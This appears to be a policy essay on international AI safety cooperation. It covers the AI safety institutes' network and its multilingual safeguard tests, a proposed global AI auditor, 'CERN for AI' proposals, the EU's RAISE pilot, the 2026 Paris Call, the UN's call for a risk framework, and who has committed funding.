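Repeating tests is closer to the job of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its original members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no laboratory, so its joint tests rely on members' staff.

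In early 2025 the network tested whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the exercise. Singapore's institute led the work, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu.

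The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to the models. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A language model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language also judged the answers, so the teams could check the automated judgments.

Safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The automated judge's reliability also varied by language. This matters for every developer that uses one model to grade another, because a judge that is unreliable in Telugu could label a harmful answer harmless, and a company that checked the judge only in English would not notice the error.

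The network concluded that human judges need clearer guidelines, that testers need to check the instructions they give to automated judges, and that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture. A literal translation of a question about cheque fraud, for example, tests very little in a country where people pay by phone.

The exercise was better at testing the method than at ranking languages. If the 6,000 prompts were spread evenly over ten languages and five subjects, each combination had about 120. A result near 50% would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a small difference between two languages could easily be due to chance. Both models were already public, so the institutes learned nothing about unreleased models.

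Countries have less reason to free-ride on this kind of test because each contributes something the others lack and gets a result it needs. Kenya, for example, has more people than Britain who can write and judge prompts in Kiswahili, and it can't learn much about safeguards in Kiswahili from tests run only in other languages.

A later exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company database. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The network again concentrated on how to run the tests rather than how the models scored. This work is progressing more slowly than the models, but countries can't compare their results until they measure the same thing in the same way.

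### A global auditor

An earlier and much more ambitious proposal appeared in *Nature* in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. *Living guidelines for generative AI*, by Claudi Bockting and four colleagues, called for an independent scientific body to test generative AI. The body would have five to ten research groups, with specialists in fields such as computer science, psychology, law and ethics. It would also have enough computing power to run full-scale models, and enough information about their code to judge how developers had trained them.

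The auditor would certify models against benchmarks, including ones for bias, hate speech and truthfulness. It would keep these tests as secret as possible to stop developers from adjusting models just to pass, as carmakers did with emissions tests.

Bockting and colleagues estimated that the auditor would cost at least $1 billion to set up, mostly for computing power. Governments and research institutes could pay some of this. Technology companies would also contribute, through an independently managed pooled fund, so that no company could pay for its own audit. As a first step, Bockting and colleagues asked for a group of experts to work out the details in early 2024, at a cost of about $1 million.

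There is still no worldwide auditor that certifies AI models, and no large fund that AI companies pay into jointly. National institutes now do some of the work such an auditor would do, and the European Commission has the legal power to demand a model's source code and parameters.

The price probably didn't help, although $1 billion is now only about a week of OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026. The estimate also assumed that the auditor needed computing power comparable to a leading developer's. A body that only tested models would need far less and could be much cheaper. Its main difficulty would be getting access to closed models, which a pooled fund doesn't solve.

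### Three versions of a "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where countries share the cost of particle accelerators that few could afford alone. "CERN for AI" has become a popular name for very different proposals. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that no single global institution coordinates research on safer AI. Not all of the proposals would fill that gap.

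| Proposal | Purpose | Cost | Membership | Dangerous results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Safety research on companies' models | Large, on the scale of CERN | Experts from governments, companies and civil society | Agreements with developers would set the terms of access |
| MAGIC | The only place allowed to build the most advanced AI | Shared by member states | Countries that ban such work elsewhere | Strict secrecy in a highly secure site |
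| *Building CERN for AI* | Trustworthy general-purpose AI made in Europe | €30–35 billion over three years | EU and nearby countries, plus trusted partners such as Canada | Access depends on a country's level of membership |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an AI Safety Project, which best fits the case for safety evidence. The project would have its own computing power and engineers, and would study companies' models under agreements with them, without having to train a frontier model itself. It also wouldn't have to be a treaty organisation, so it could start sooner and recruit experts from companies and charities. Its success would depend on the agreements with companies, and a company that disliked the first results could refuse to renew.

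*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes avoiding that problem by removing companies from advanced AI. Member countries would ban the most advanced AI development everywhere except at one joint site, and scientists who left the site would have to sign agreements not to do similar work elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that centralising and suppressing safety research could make it inefficient, and that many independent groups would probably make faster progress. The United States and China would also have to give up their own frontier projects, which neither has shown any sign of doing.

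*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a European institution that would be more an AI developer than a safety laboratory. It would study how models work and how to make them reliable, but also scale promising methods into advanced systems, build applications and work on hardware. Outside teams would do some of the work, and in-house staff would do the parts that need close collaboration and security. A board of member countries would have final control, and two expert boards would check that the work followed the institution's mission and advise on scaling and releasing models.

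The €30–35 billion comes from an earlier report by the same think tank, the International Center for Future Generations, which allocated it mainly to competitive computing power. The plan would spend at least €10 billion a year. One year of that spending could run Britain's AI Security Institute for more than 140 years at its original budget of £60 million a year, but it is only about a quarter of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. The plan would cost far more than anyone has spent on safety research and might still leave Europe behind the frontier.

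Part of the laboratory's money would come from industry partners, licensing, and renting out computing power. A laboratory that earns money from its models has some of the same reasons as a company to avoid bad news about them, so its models would need independent testing too.

### Where the comparison with CERN fails

CERN's founding convention keeps it out of military work and requires that its findings "be published or otherwise made generally available". Open publication suits research on the Higgs boson, which nobody can use in an attack. But an AI laboratory would sometimes discover how to remove a model's safeguards, and publishing that could cause the harm the laboratory was meant to prevent.

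Physicists also needed CERN because no company was going to build a giant particle accelerator. In AI, companies already have the best equipment, and they pay researchers far more than a public laboratory is likely to. CERN can also plan over decades. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine started up in 2008. An AI laboratory that took 14 years to open would have missed every model that now worries governments, and it would have to replace its chips every few years.

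CERN's members also agree on what the laboratory is for. A four-week course project on the blog of BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, points out that it is often unclear whether proposals for a CERN for AI are meant to promote safety or more capable AI. It also warns that the familiar name could give people false confidence that they know how to run such an organisation. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, supports the idea but thinks it lacks a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*).

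CERN's members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, so a small country can take part without paying as much as Germany. Governments could still use this rule to share the costs of a joint testing fund, even without building a laboratory.

### RAISE and the European Union

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a CERN-like institution for AI in 2024. The Commission has since described the EU's planned €20 billion fund for AI data centres as "akin to a CERN for AI".

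RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the closest thing to an actual institution. The European Commission launched a pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. RAISE brings together computing power, data and researchers, mostly so that scientists can use AI in fields such as medicine and climate research. It also supports research on AI itself.

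Before the pilot's launch, the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* argued that Europe's slow adoption of AI in science reflected a deeper lack of trustworthy European AI. It also recommended different levels of access for results with dangerous uses. This was advice to the Commission and doesn't describe the pilot's rules.

The pilot's budget is about one three-hundredth of the think tank's plan. All EU countries help pay for it through Horizon Europe, but little of the money is likely to produce evidence about whether language models are safe. The Commission could change this fairly cheaply by reserving part of the computing time for independent tests.

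### What middle powers could do

Countries other than the United States and China have another reason to work together, because most of them can't build a frontier model alone. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) announced a proposal for them to develop advanced AI jointly. Its contributors, who include Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Oxford, warn that a country without its own models or chips will have to choose between "dependence and weakness".

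*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a different arrangement, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The partnership would give allies access to better models and chips but make them more dependent on the United States.

Middle powers could produce safety evidence sooner by testing AI than by paying to build it. Testers from a country without a frontier AI company also have less to gain from a favourable result. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a charity's call for proposals, suggests that these countries could serve as independent evaluators and check whether others are keeping an agreement on AI. Singapore would be a plausible host because it has already brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on research priorities.

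Astralis and its partner, Macroscopic Ventures, expect to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The grants are for people who study and promote the role of middle powers, so the money could improve the plans but won't pay for a laboratory.

Several of these efforts rely on the same people. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, advises the Astralis call and helped write the Paris Peace Forum proposal, while his nonprofit, LawZero, has a grant from the Alignment Project. This overlap is understandable in a small field, and he is one of its most respected scientists. But governments that want several independent opinions should check how many of those opinions come from the same group of people.

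### The Paris Call

On September 21, 2026, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. But on November 9, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes a promise by its signatories to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks and stress test results. This would be a cheap way to let governments without their own institutes use other countries' work. The declaration also gives the institutes' network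 a role in making results easier to compare.

Developers promise to disclose known risks and to maintain ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training. But they will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could sign without giving outsiders any new access. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone promises to share more information about serious incidents.

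The list of signatories grew quickly. On the first day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch version, published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

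The wording also changed. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. Verification is a useful addition, but the declaration doesn't say who would verify what or who would pay for it.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, which seems fair, since it sets no common limits on risk and no penalties. Macron has suggested requiring companies to accept its principles before they can sell in a market, which would give the declaration more force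 if governments adopted the idea.

### The UN Secretary-General's call

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit in Barbados by asking countries to begin talks on a global framework for managing AI risks. He wanted the framework ready within a year, with credible independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that can't put these into practice alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

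A year is very little time for more than 190 governments to agree, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December to a successor who may have other priorities. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel, so it could well oppose a framework with oversight powers. Still, the UN includes countries that other efforts leave out. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI before.

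Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. In New Delhi in February, he set a $3 billion target for basic AI capacity in developing countries, including skills, data and affordable computing power. The Barbados summit called for regional pools of GPUs. At the rental prices used earlier, a pool of 1,000 H100s would cost about $13 million to $26 million a year, excluding staff. A university in Kenya or Jamaica could use a small part of such a pool to test models in local languages, if the fund's rules set aside time for this work.

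### Who has committed money

Few of these initiatives have money behind them, and some of the money that does exist pays for other things.

| Initiative | Money committed | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | British government support | Reviews of existing evidence |
| Institutes' network | Members' staff, plus more than $11 million in pledges from 2024 | Joint tests, and research on AI-generated content |
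| Alignment Project | £27 million from governments, companies and charities | Safety research grants |
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | AI for science, and some research on AI |
| Astralis call | About $10 million from charities | Work on the role of middle powers |
| "CERN for AI" proposals and the global auditor | None | |
| Paris Call and UN risk framework | None | |

The Alignment Project is the nearest thing to a joint public fund for safety research. It shows that a few governments can pool money without a treaty or a new building, though its total funding is less than half the annual budget of Britain's own institute.

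Pledges can also fall through. The $11 million the network announced in 2024 included $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development, which the American government dismantled the following year.
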